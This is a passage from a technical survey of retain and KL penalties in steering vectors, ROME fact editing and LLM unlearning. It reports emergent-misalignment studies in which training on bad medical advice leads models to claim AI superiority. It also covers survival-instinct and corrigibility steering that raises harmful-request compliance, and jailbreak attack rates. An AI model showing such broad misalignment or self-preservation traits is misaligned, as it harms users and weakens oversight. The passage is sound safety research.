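Some other methods apply the vector only at tokens where the text so far shows the unwanted behavior, and *GAPS* (2026) also turns steering on or off for each neuron. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* avoids the problem by training new vectors for every prompt.

### Confining bad advice to medicine

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmful examples from one field can make it give harmful answers on almost any subject, an effect called emergent misalignment. Steering vectors can cause it too. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, a vector trained on a single example of harmful code made harmful answers to unrelated questions more likely.

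Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, tried to train a model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves normally. They had GPT-4o write medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, and fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 of the wrong answers. They then asked the model eight open-ended general questions, many times each, and had another language model judge the replies. About 40 percent of the replies were misaligned. Some claimed that AI is superior to humans or that women must support men as leaders. On medical questions, the model gave bad advice about 60 percent of the time.

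Adding good advice from other fields to the training data didn't confine the misalignment to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. The broad misalignment disappeared at about one bad example to twelve good ones, but at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

A KL penalty did separate the two. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each medical example as one with the same structure in another field, such as finance. They trained on the bad medical answers while penalizing the KL divergence between the original chat model and the tuned one on the rewritten examples, which included both right and wrong answers. The wrong answers probably help because a broadly misaligned model would be more likely than the original to continue a piece of bad financial advice, which raises the KL divergence on that text.

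With the penalty, models gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and gave no misaligned replies to the general questions. The method worked for a single steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, each at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. A constant vector can therefore be selective enough for this task. The adapters could scale their effect with the input, yet without the penalty they also became broadly misaligned. The difficulty therefore comes more from which solution training reaches than from what the intervention can represent.

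The best KL weight for the steering vector was 1,000,000, but how strong a penalty that is depends on how the code averages the KL. For example, PyTorch's built-in KL function defaults to dividing by both the number of positions and the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, a weight of 1,000,000 under that default is equivalent to a weight of about 7 on the ordinary per-position KL.

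When the penalty weight was too low, some models showed no general misalignment until the researchers scaled up the trained parameters. Training had learned the broad direction, but too weakly for it to show. At higher penalty weights, scaling up didn't produce general misalignment. Anyone with a trained vector can run this check in minutes by raising α and repeating the off-target test.

The researchers also compared the paths the steering vector took during training under different penalty weights. Three directions accounted for 79 percent of the variation, and raising the weight mainly suppressed movement along the first. The three together were not enough to reproduce the misaligned behavior, so the first cannot be called the direction of general misalignment.

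Repeated training also produced narrow models when it used very few examples, about 4 for the rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for the rank-32 adapter. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all their misaligned replies were in Mandarin.

A later adapter for a different model, Qwen3-14B, shows a less complete separation. The adapter, cds-jb's *em-bad_medical-narrow* on Hugging Face, uses a KL penalty on well-behaved replies to general questions. The table compares it with a twin adapter trained for broad misalignment, using eight questions of each kind and 50 replies per question.

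| Model | Misaligned, medical questions | Misaligned, general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Broad adapter | 43.5% | 23.8% |
| Adapter with KL penalty | 32.2% | 3.8% |

The penalty removed most of the general misalignment, but also about a quarter of the intended effect. About 15 of 400 replies (3.8 percent) were still misaligned. A companion adapter trained on risky financial advice, *em risky financial narrow*, needed extra retain prompts because the original set didn't cover the kind of questions that still produced misaligned replies. A KL penalty can also make some benign but unusual tasks much harder to learn, as *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found.

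### Why training finds the broad solution

Soligo and colleagues compared the efficiency of the narrow and general solutions in all three setups. They rescaled the trained parameters to a range of sizes and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice at each size. The general solution's lowest loss was below the narrow solution's, and it usually occurred at a smaller size.

For stability, they mixed noise into the trained parameters with the formula

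$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

where x is the trained vector or matrix and y is random noise perpendicular to it. At ε = 0.6, for example, the result contains 80 percent of x. At every noise level they tried, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the general one's.

The researchers also trained narrow solutions with the KL penalty, then removed it and continued training. The steering vector and the adapters all drifted back to general misalignment. Adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow, which they thought unsurprising given how strong the penalty is. A retain penalty has to stay on until training ends, and any later training on the same data needs it too.

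The third comparison, from a 2025 talk by Soligo and colleagues, used ordinary pretraining text. For a given parameter size, the general solution changed the model's predictions on that text more than the narrow one did. The general solution also moved the model about twice as far from the original in KL on medical questions, where there was no penalty. The researchers took this as a sign that misalignment is a well-represented concept in the model, so a small push along its direction has an unusually large effect.

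One author suggested in a discussion that the narrow solution may do worse because it has to recognize medical questions, and mistakes greatly increase the loss. Suppose the general solution always gives the trained answer a probability of 0.7, while the narrow one gives it 0.8 on the nine in ten medical questions it recognizes and 0.01 on the rest. The narrow solution has the higher average probability, 0.72, but its cross-entropy is 0.66, against 0.36 for the general one. The questions it fails to recognize contribute 0.46 of that 0.66.

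A reader objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and that a model could treat unclear questions as medical without starting to praise Hitler. Another reader replied that even slight uncertainty matters. A question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, and a narrow model that is 95 percent sure it's medical has to hold back its bad advice a little, while a model that gives bad advice about everything doesn't. If this is right, the narrow model should be less confident in its bad advice when a question seems less medical. That would be easy to test, but nobody in the discussion reported doing so.

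A more serious doubt is that the comparison may not show anything specific to misalignment. The general solution minimizes the loss on medical advice, while the narrow one minimizes that loss plus a penalty. Whatever the subject, successful training will give the general solution a lower loss on the training task, and removing the penalty will let the narrow solution drift towards it. The two-direction example above contains nothing about misalignment, yet it reproduces the main measurements. Its narrow vector is 3.5 times as long as its general one, and noise at ε = 0.1 changes the narrow vector's effect on medical questions by about a third, compared with half a percent for the general vector.

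The experiments therefore explain little about why training favors the broad solution. They establish that bad medical advice shares a strong direction with other kinds of misalignment in these models, which nobody could have assumed in advance. Several readers thought this was the more interesting puzzle. Some suggested that the easiest way to make a chat model malicious is to change the character it plays, because that change, unlike a conditional rule, doesn't depend on the input. Another pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, so a model could fit most of the data by learning something like that instruction. The authors say that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, that they haven't tested these measures as predictors, and that they ran no experiments on pretraining.

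Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrower solutions without using a penalty. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised the rate to move the model out of its current solution. They then looked for any run that had both better alignment and lower training loss than another. The largest difference they found was small, and it shrank as they evaluated more replies. All the runs may have ended in the same solution, so narrower ones could still exist. Changing the schedule takes much less work than building a retain set, but it didn't help here.

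### OPIUM: matching hidden activations

A retain penalty can also repair an existing vector. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, a workshop paper, start from a vector v_A that they computed by subtracting average activations. It produces the intended behavior but also makes the model comply with more harmful requests. They train a replacement v with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(v)=\big\|z^{v}(x_A)-z^{v_A}(x_A)\big\|^2+\lambda\,\big\|z^{v}(x_B)-z^{0}(x_B)\big\|^2$$

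where z is the hidden activation at the prompt's last token, a few layers above the vector, and the superscript gives the vector in use. On benign prompts x_A, the new vector should have the same effect as the old one. On harmful prompts x_B, it should have no effect. The first term plays the part of the target loss, so the method needs no example replies. Comparing hidden activations also avoids computing probabilities over the vocabulary, but the squared distance counts every change equally, whether or not it affects the output.

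After each step, the method rescales v to the length of v_A. Otherwise, the optimizer could reduce the second term by shrinking the vector. If narrow effects need longer vectors, this fixed length can make the vector too weak. In the two-direction example, a vector that spares other questions but has the broad vector's length would raise the log-odds on medical questions by 1.1, well short of 4.

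Aravindan and colleagues trained on 32 benign and 32 harmful prompts and tested two traits, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) and survival instinct, on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The original corrigibility vector raised the share of 320 harmful requests that Qwen complied with from 28.7 to 45.0 percent. The standard fix, which removes the vector's component along a refusal direction, didn't fully restore safety on Qwen and weakened the trait on Llama.

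OPIUM reduced Qwen's compliance to 26.6 percent when it compared activations at layer 24, six layers above the vector. When it compared them at the final layer, compliance was 34.1 percent, still above the unsteered model. Raising λ from 10 to 25 in that setting increased compliance slightly, from 33.1 to 34.7 percent. With 320 requests, each figure has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the fall from 45.0 percent is clear, but most differences between settings are not.

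On Llama, compliance fell from 25.6 percent without any vector to between 17 and 20 percent with the corrected corrigibility vector, depending on the layer. Fewer harmful answers are welcome, but the drop is still a form of drift, because the loss was supposed to return the model to its unsteered behavior on these prompts.

The second experiment reversed the roles. A refusal vector makes a model safer but also makes it refuse harmless requests. The researchers trained a replacement to match the refusal vector on harmful prompts and the unsteered model on harmless ones.

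| Model and vector | Harmless requests fully answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen, refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen, OPIUM | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama, none | 43.7% | 25.3% |
| Llama, refusal vector | 39.0% | 15.3% |
| Llama, OPIUM | 41.0% | 20.3% |

On Qwen, OPIUM got the model answering harmless requests again but lost almost three quarters of the safety gain. On Llama, both figures were about halfway between their values with no vector and with the refusal vector, and the gain on harmless requests is only about six prompts out of 318. Halving the strength of the original vector might have done as well, but the comparison doesn't include that.

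Aravindan and colleagues also note that a behavior and its side effect may be hard to separate. If a vector makes a model answer in another language, the model should refuse in that language too, but matching the original model on harmful prompts would make it refuse in English. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) corrects vectors under fixed limits on lost steering effect and false refusals, whereas OPIUM balances its two aims in a single loss.

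### KL-then-steer: training the model to tolerate vectors

An earlier method, KL-then-steer, trains the model instead of the steering vectors. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Steering Without Side Effects* to steer Llama 2 Chat 7B towards refusing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) without making its ordinary answers worse. During training, the method adds a random steering vector at a random strength and updates a rank-128 adapter to reduce the KL from the steered model to the original, unsteered one on harmless chat prompts. One batch in eight has no vector, so that the model also keeps its normal behavior when it isn't steered.

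In principle, this could teach the model to ignore steering altogether. Stickland and colleagues found that vectors still worked on jailbreaks, and they attribute this to the use of ordinary questions as training prompts. So the method depends on the retain training not carrying over to jailbreaks.

The researchers measured answer quality with MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10.

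| Steering strength | Original model | After KL-then-steer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 6.63 |
| −0.5 | 6.05 | 6.43 |
| −0.75 | 4.67 | 5.17 |

At the highest strength, an attack that starts the model's reply with a harmful opening succeeded 74 percent of the time on both models, down from about 90 percent without steering. KL-then-steer therefore preserved some answer quality at the same level of protection, but most of the loss in quality remained. When the unsteered batches were left out of training, the trained model's score at zero strength fell from 6.63 to 6.44.

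Training the model took about 12 hours on one GPU, far longer than training a vector, but the trained model also worked with a new kind of vector, meant to stop it from agreeing with users' wrong answers. With this vector at a strength of −1, the trained model chose the user's suggestion 35 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the original model, and answered more questions correctly.

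The researchers also tried steering only when a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, flagged the prompt as unsafe. The classifier flagged none of the MT-Bench prompts, so the original model kept its unsteered score of 6.53 at a strength of −0.5. Jailbreaks succeeded 20.0 percent of the time, compared with 19.3 percent when the vector was always on and 20.3 percent with no steering.

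## Use the essence term in a rank-one edit

ROME applies its retain penalty to a single vector before it changes any weights. The penalty is a KL term on the prompt "{subject} is a", which Meng and colleagues added to preserve what they call the subject's essence. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should still describe it as a tower.

### Writing "Paris" into one matrix

The edit should make the model complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle". ROME changes only W, the second matrix of the MLP in a middle layer. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues chose layer 18. They based this choice on an experiment in which they scrambled the subject's name with noise, then restored the original activations piece by piece. Restoring middle-layer MLP outputs at the name's last token helped a lot to recover the right answer.

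The first step is to find the key k\*, which represents the Space Needle. ROME runs the model on 20 texts that end in "Space Needle", each with different random words in front, and averages the inputs to W at the name's last token. Words after the name can't affect the key, because a GPT model processes text from left to right.

The second step finds the value v\*, the output of W that makes the model answer "Paris". All weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts a vector z, which replaces the MLP's output at the name's last token:

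$$v_*=\arg\min_z\;\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log P_z(\text{Paris}\mid x_j+p)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot\mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid p')\big)$$

Here x_j is a random prefix, p is "The Space Needle is in" and p′ is "Space Needle is a". P is the original model's distribution and P_z is the distribution with z in place. The first part is the target loss and the second is the essence term. Because P_z comes first in the KL, the essence term penalizes raising the probability of words that were unlikely under the original model more than lowering the probability of words that were likely.

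The third step changes W so that it maps k\* to v\*. Many matrices do this, and ROME picks the one that best preserves the mappings already in W. Let the columns of K be existing keys and those of V their values, and assume that W is the least-squares fit between them, so that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Minimizing ‖ŴK − V‖² under the constraint Ŵk\* = v\*, with a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, so

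$$\hat W = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The constraint fixes Λ. V no longer appears in the equation, so ROME needs only the keys, which it collects from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. It can reuse the C computed from these keys for every edit to the same layer. One edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on a GPU.

### The weight and position of the KL term

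The loss printed in the ROME paper has no λ. The appendix sets λ to 100, but the released configuration for GPT-2 XL uses 0.0625, as do many later toolkits. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), which applies ROME to a small model trained on synthetic data, uses 3.

The KL weight λ limits how large the KL can be when training stops early. Training ends after 20 steps, or sooner if the total loss falls to 0.05. No part of the loss can be negative, so after an early stop the KL is at most 0.05/λ. With λ at 100, the limit is 0.0005 nats, and a word's probability can rise from 0.1 percent to only about 0.2 percent. With λ at 0.0625, the limit is 0.8 nats, and the same word can reach about 18 percent. The code also applies weight decay to the change in the value and caps the length of that change. At the lower λ, these may restrain the edit more than the KL term does.

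The code also measures the KL at a different position from the one the formula suggests. It runs the model on "Space Needle is a" but compares the two distributions at the last token of "Space Needle", where the model predicts the word after the name. The words "is a" come after that position, so replacing them with other words leaves the KL unchanged. Likely continuations of the name alone include "is", "was" and a comma, which give much less evidence of whether the model still identifies the Space Needle as a tower than the prediction after "is a", where the model has to name a kind of thing.

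### What the covariance matrix protects

C, which Meng and colleagues call an uncentered covariance, protects other subjects. Suppose W receives another subject's key, k. The edit changes the output by

$$(\hat W-W)\,k=(v_*-Wk_*)\cdot\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The first factor, the residual, is the full change that the edit makes for the Space Needle. The fraction is the share of that change that leaks to k.

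For example, suppose each key has only two numbers. The first is 3 for every token in the Wikipedia sample, and the second averages zero with a mean square of 0.09. C is then proportional to a diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 0.09. The table gives the leak for three invented keys, first with the identity matrix in place of C and then with C.

| Subject | Key | Leak without C | Leak with C |
|---|---|---|---|
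| Space Needle | (3, 1) | 100% | 100% |
| Smith Tower | (3, 0.5) | 95% | 54% |
| Pike Place Market | (3, 0) | 90% | 8% |

C⁻¹ gives less weight to the first number, which all keys share, and more to the second, which distinguishes the Space Needle. The market therefore receives little of the change. The Smith Tower, another Seattle landmark, has some of the same distinctive component and receives more than half of the change.

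*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that ROME's update minimizes the variance of the output it adds, given that k\* must produce v\*. In the example, using C reduces the average squared leak over the Wikipedia keys from 0.81 to 0.08. But the leak can still be large for some neighbors. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) points out that the leak is zero only if the two keys are perpendicular after multiplication by C^(−1/2), and the keys of related subjects often aren't.

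The leak also grows with the residual, so the essence term can affect other subjects indirectly. The term might reduce the leak by keeping v\* close to the old value. It could also increase the leak, since avoiding side effects on one prompt may require a longer vector, as it did for the narrow steering vectors of Soligo and colleagues.

A single ROME edit does modest damage to facts about other subjects. Meng and colleagues measured this with CounterFact, a test set they built of false facts, along with questions about other subjects that share the original answer. For example, one edit moves a university from Ankara to Glasgow, and the related questions are about where other Ankara organizations have their headquarters. On GPT-2 XL, the original answer was more likely than the new one for 78.1 percent of such questions before editing and 75.4 percent after a ROME edit. Fine-tuning one layer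 reduced the figure to 40.4 percent.

### Evidence for the essence term

C can't protect the edited subject's other facts. The key at "Space Needle" is nearly the same whether the question is about its location, height or architect, apart from the influence of any words before the name, so each question retrieves the new value almost in full. Only the choice of v\* can protect those other facts, through the essence term and the limits on the value's size.

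No published experiment appears to have removed the essence term while leaving everything else unchanged. Meng and colleagues did this for the random prefixes, and ROME's overall score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1, but their appendices include no such test of the essence term. At two seconds per edit, repeating their 7,500 GPT-2 XL edits with λ set to zero would take about four hours, plus evaluation time.

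Sample texts from Meng and colleagues show that a subject can lose its essence even with the term in place. One edit names Microsoft as the developer of *Sonic Drift 2*, a video game. The edited GPT-2 XL then wrote that Microsoft had used *Sonic Drift 2* for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues report that fine-tuning, which had no essence term, almost always lost the fact that this was a game, while ROME did so only sometimes. The two methods differ in many other ways, so the essence term may not be the reason. The larger GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, still treated the subject as a game after a ROME edit. Meng and colleagues say that this kind of damage is easier to spot by reading than to measure.

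Later work suggests that other constraints can replace the essence term. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, restrict the change in the hidden activation to two directions, one that raises the new answer's logit and one that supports the old answer. The edit swaps the activation's strengths along these directions. They consider a KL term and weight decay unnecessary under this restriction, and report that their method preserves unedited knowledge much better than AlphaEdit. But they also remove features that many entities share from the key, which reduces the edit's effect on other subjects, so the comparison with AlphaEdit doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the KL term.

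### Other facts about the same subject

The clearest evidence of the essence term's limits comes from asking an edited model about the subject's other properties. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang et al., 2025) tested single edits to GPT-J on a set of 1,683 facts. It reports that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York tends to answer "New York" even when asked for the tower's color.

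After ROME edits, the average probability of the right answer on such questions fell from 8.8 to 3.3 percent, while the edited object averaged 48.4 percent. The right answer was more likely than the edited object in 79.7 percent of cases before the edits and 11.9 percent after. For questions about neighboring subjects, that share fell only from 82.4 to 79.5 percent, so a test limited to neighbors would miss most of the damage.

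Mentioning the edited fact can also make the model's answers about other subjects less accurate. When the edited sentence came before a question about a neighboring subject, the edited model gave the right answer a higher probability than the edited object in 30.4 percent of cases, compared with 62.0 percent for the unedited model with the same prompt.

Wang and colleagues traced much of the problem to attention. In the edited model, some attention heads at the end of the prompt gave too much weight to the subject's last token. Restoring the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers cut the edited object's probability by more than half on both kinds of question. The essence term, as coded, is unlikely to prevent this because it applies to the prediction made at the subject's last token, while the damage occurs when later tokens attend to that position.

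Their remedy adds a penalty to the value loss for changes in attention, but only for heads that drift too far. Across five models and five editing methods, scores on the two kinds of question rose by up to 296 and 131 percent, with very little loss of edit success. These are relative gains, and some of the starting scores were very low.

In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues found the same weakness with different questions. For instance, when they edited a footballer's citizenship to British, the model's answers about his wife and other relationships also became British. The table gives their results for GPT-J. The first column shows how often the new answer was more likely than the old one on a paraphrase of the edited statement. The other two show how often the right answer stayed more likely than the edited object.

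| Method | Paraphrases | Other subjects | Same subject, other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 83.7% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning with capped weight changes | 47.4% | 80.1% | 89.1% |
| MEND | 51.2% | 53.8% | 99.2% |
| ROME | 99.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| RETS | 74.2% | 65.5% | 83.3% |

The unedited model scores 100 percent in the last column because the researchers built those questions from its own top predictions. This probably explains why ROME does better here than in the tests by Wang and colleagues, where the original model was often unsure of the right answer.

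MEND (which trains a separate network to produce edits) and capped fine-tuning preserve most of the subject's other facts, but their edits carry over to only about half of the paraphrases. ROME's edits carry over to nearly all paraphrases, but also to many questions unrelated to the edit. Both happen because ROME changes the value at the subject's name, where the model hasn't yet read the question.

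RETS, the researchers' own method, makes the edit at the last token of the question, in a later layer. The key there depends on both the subject and what the question asks, so different subjects have similar keys when the question is the same. RETS therefore adds keys from prompts that ask the same question about other subjects to C. Adding them raised the score for other subjects from 23.7 to 65.5 percent, which is direct evidence that C can protect other subjects if it contains the right keys. However, RETS succeeds on fewer paraphrases than ROME, and the fluency score falls from 620.5 to 542.4.

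Preserving everything about the subject would also be wrong. After ROME edited a model to put Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that Loch Lomond was nearby, which is a reasonable consequence of the edit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) separates the facts that should change with an edit from those that shouldn't. If the edit changes the president of the United States, the first lady has to change too, but the capital, currency, language and continent go into the set of facts to preserve. For the Space Needle, a similar set could include its height and architect but not its country. That set would check facts that a single "is a" prompt doesn't cover.

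### What later editors keep

MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once, keeps the KL term when it optimizes the new value, then spreads the change over several layers. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference in the weight update is that ROME requires the edited weights to map k\* exactly to v\*, whereas MEMIT accepts a least-squares compromise between new and existing associations. AlphaEdit uses MEMIT's value optimization, including the KL term, and adds its projection when it computes the weight change.

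The projection protects other keys, so it doesn't help with different questions about the same subject. MEMIT also has this weakness. When Wang and colleagues tested MEMIT on GPT-J, the edited model gave the right answer about another property of the subject a higher probability than the edited object in only 17.4 percent of cases. For PMET, a later variant, the figure was 27.7 percent.

Papers on these methods sometimes write the KL with the reference model first, as Wang and colleagues do for ROME. The released ROME code puts the changed model first, as in the original formula. The code is easy to misread because PyTorch's KL function averages under its second argument.

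Liu, Gao and Wu (2026), in *MetaKE*, identify a further problem with using one KL weight for every fact. For a single edit, they approximate the share of the planned change that MEMIT actually writes as ρ/(1 + ρ), where

$$\rho=k_*^{\top}(C+K_pK_p^{\top})^{-1}k_*$$

and K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. With no earlier edits, ρ is the denominator in ROME's leak formula. A fact with ρ = 9 gets 90 percent of its planned change, and one with ρ = 1 gets half. In a sample of 500 edits from a question-answering dataset, zsRE, the 95th percentile of ρ was 49 times the 5th. On CounterFact, the ratio was between 4 and 5.

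The KL weight limits the planned change without accounting for this share. A KL weight that suits one fact can therefore leave another only partly edited, or allow a planned change too large for the weight update to carry out. MetaKE simulates the weight update while it optimizes the value, and uses the simulated weights to measure both the edit's success and the drift on unrelated prompts. ROME's essence term, in contrast, tests the new value only at the subject's own token, so its loss doesn't measure leaks to other subjects.

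## Add a retain term to an unlearning loss

Unlearning makes a model worse on purpose, and the texts it should forget are often close to texts it should keep. Most methods therefore minimize a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L(\theta)=\lambda_F\,L_{\text{forget}}(\theta;F)+\lambda_R\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta;R)$$

F is the forget set and R is the retain set. The forget loss can be gradient ascent or ordinary training towards a refusal such as "No idea". The gradient ascent loss has no minimum, so training on it eventually ruins the whole model if nothing stops it. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a milder version whose gradient on a text shrinks as the model becomes less likely than the original to produce that text.

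### What each retain term preserves

| Retain term | Loss on retained text | Gradient before any change |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_θ(next token) | Usually not zero |
| KL to the reference model | KL(p_ref ‖ p_θ) | Zero |
| Activation distance | ‖h_θ − h_ref‖² at one layer | Zero |

A cross-entropy retain term preserves the model's ability to predict the retained text and can improve it. Gradient difference, a common baseline, combines this term with gradient ascent. Recent methods still use it, including the one in *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026).

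An improvement on the retain set can hide damage elsewhere. *Unlearning That Lasts* tested unlearning on 100 questions about five historical events, such as the Salem witch trials. The retain questions covered related events, with 400 used for training and 100 held out. After 60 epochs of gradient difference, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy rose from 52.6 to 58.9 percent on the retain questions used for training but fell from 60.1 to 48.8 percent on the held-out ones. The model had memorized the retained answers while losing similar knowledge. With the highest retain weight, accuracy on the training questions reached 84.4 percent. A penalty for departing from the reference model did little better on the held-out questions, at 50.4 percent, but accuracy on the training questions also fell, to 49.2 percent, so the damage was at least partly visible on the retain set.

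In unlearning, a KL term can preserve leaks along with the reference model's other mistakes, because the reference model still contains the forget-set information. If the reference model gives a forgotten person's name a 5 percent probability in answer to a retained question about a colleague, the KL term trains the new model to keep that probability, whereas cross-entropy on the correct answer pushes it down.

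RMU pushes the hidden activations on forget texts towards a random direction at one layer. Its retain term penalizes the distance between that layer's activations on retained texts and their original values. RMU does not change the later layers, so matching the original activations exactly at every token position would also preserve the output. In the test on historical events, accuracy on the held-out retain set was 59.1 percent after RMU, nearly as high as before, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 59.6 to 49.6 percent.

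Methods that teach a model to refuse can also use answer preservation, a retain term listed in *SEPS*. On retained questions, it keeps the probability of the original answer high and lowers the probability of a refusal, without using a reference model.

### Conflicting gradients

Suppose we now want the Wexcombe model to forget where the museum is and answer "unknown", but still say that the library is in Leeds. As before, a affects the answers about both buildings, while b affects only the answer about the museum. The forget loss raises both numbers and the retain loss lowers a, so they push a, the number for the shared feature, in opposite directions until training shifts the forgetting to b.

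In a real model, the conflict shows up in the gradients. Let g_F and g_R be the gradients of the ordinary prediction losses on the forget and retain sets. A small training step of size η on the retain set changes the forget-set loss by about −η g_F·g_R. If the dot product is positive, the step improves predictions on both sets and so restores some of what the model should forget. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) shows that this dot product also determines the smallest drop in retain performance that a given amount of forgetting must cause.

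Other papers take the forget gradient from the unlearning loss, which reverses its sign, so a negative dot product indicates conflict. On LLaVA, a model that reads images and text, *AIM* (2026) measured an average cosine of about −0.12 between the forget and retain gradients in the image encoder, with stronger conflict in later layers. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) found negative values for every method it tried on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. An average can understate the problem, because the conflict varies between directions within a weight matrix. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that in directions where the conflict is strong, any small update that helps one objective hurts the other.

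One remedy is to remove the part of the forget gradient that lies along the retain gradient. As *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) shows, this cancels the change in retain loss to first order and leaves

$$\Delta L_{\text{retain}}\approx \tfrac12\,\eta^2\, g_\perp^{\top} H\, g_\perp$$

where g_⊥ is the projected forget gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss. With a KL retain term, projection does nothing at the start, because the retain gradient is zero. H is then the Fisher matrix, so the damage that projection leaves behind is the same quantity that the KL term measures.

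SAGO, the method in the two-task paper, is stricter and keeps only the components of the forget gradient that have the same sign as the retain gradient. Its updates aligned with the retain gradient more closely than those of any other method tested. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* (Cheng et al., 2026) combines projection with an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts penalty weights during training.

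### Why a retain term can lag

The Wexcombe example also shows the effect of combining a flat retain term with a strong forget loss. The forget loss is −log P("unknown") for the museum, and the retain term is the reference-to-edited KL for the library. The table gives the result of gradient descent with a step size of 1 and equal weights on the two terms.

| Step | "Unknown", museum | "Unknown", library | Forget loss's push on a | KL's pull on a |
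|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 0.88 | 0 |
| 1 | 44% | 25% | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 76% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 88% | 29% | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The KL term catches up with the forget gradient only at step 3, when the library's wrong answers have tripled. After that it slowly reduces them. Cross-entropy on "Leeds" would act on *a* from the start, but with a strength of only 0.12, so the library's wrong answers would still reach 23 percent after one step. The size of the forget gradient matters more here than the flatness of the retain term.

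*Unlearning That Lasts* therefore changes the forget loss too. Its method, JensUn, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence for both terms:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

On the forget set, P puts all its probability on the next token of "No idea". If the model gives that token probability q, the absolute gradients over all logits sum to 2(1 − q) for KL and q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) for JSD. At q = 0.001, these sums are 2.0 and 0.007, so the KL gradient is almost 300 times larger at the start. The JSD sum never exceeds about 0.31. JSD also weakens the retain term, since it is only about a quarter of KL for small changes. The better balance therefore comes from weakening the forget term more than the retain term.

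The table shows results on the historical questions after 10 epochs with five paraphrases of each question. A forget question counts as answered if the model gets any version of it right. The win rate compares the unlearned model's replies to 300 general instructions with the original model's, and 0.5 means equal quality.

| Method | Forget questions answered | Held-out retain questions answered | Win rate |
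|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0% | 60.1% | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | 2.0% | 46.8% | 0.22 |
| KL for both terms | 1.0% | 51.3% | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0.0% | 56.0% | 0.48 |

The win rates differ by far more than their standard error of about 0.03. The gap in retain accuracy between KL and JensUn is less certain because it was measured on only 100 distinct questions. The comparison changes both the forget and retain terms at once, so it can't show whether JSD is a better retain term or only a gentler forget loss.

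JensUn's retain term also took longer to work than its forget term. Retain accuracy fell over the first 50 steps. After 100 steps the model could answer none of the forget questions, but retain accuracy did not recover until about step 175. Stopping at step 100 would have left damage that further training repaired.

JensUn also damaged some knowledge related to what it removed. On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, it reduced a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model's accuracy on related questions from about 60 percent to between 41 and 42 percent. Gradient difference did slightly worse on those questions and removed less of the target knowledge. In the historical test, JensUn led to refusals or broken text on 0.5 percent of retained questions about space missions and 9 percent of those close to the Cod Wars, another forgotten topic.

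### Cross-entropy against KL

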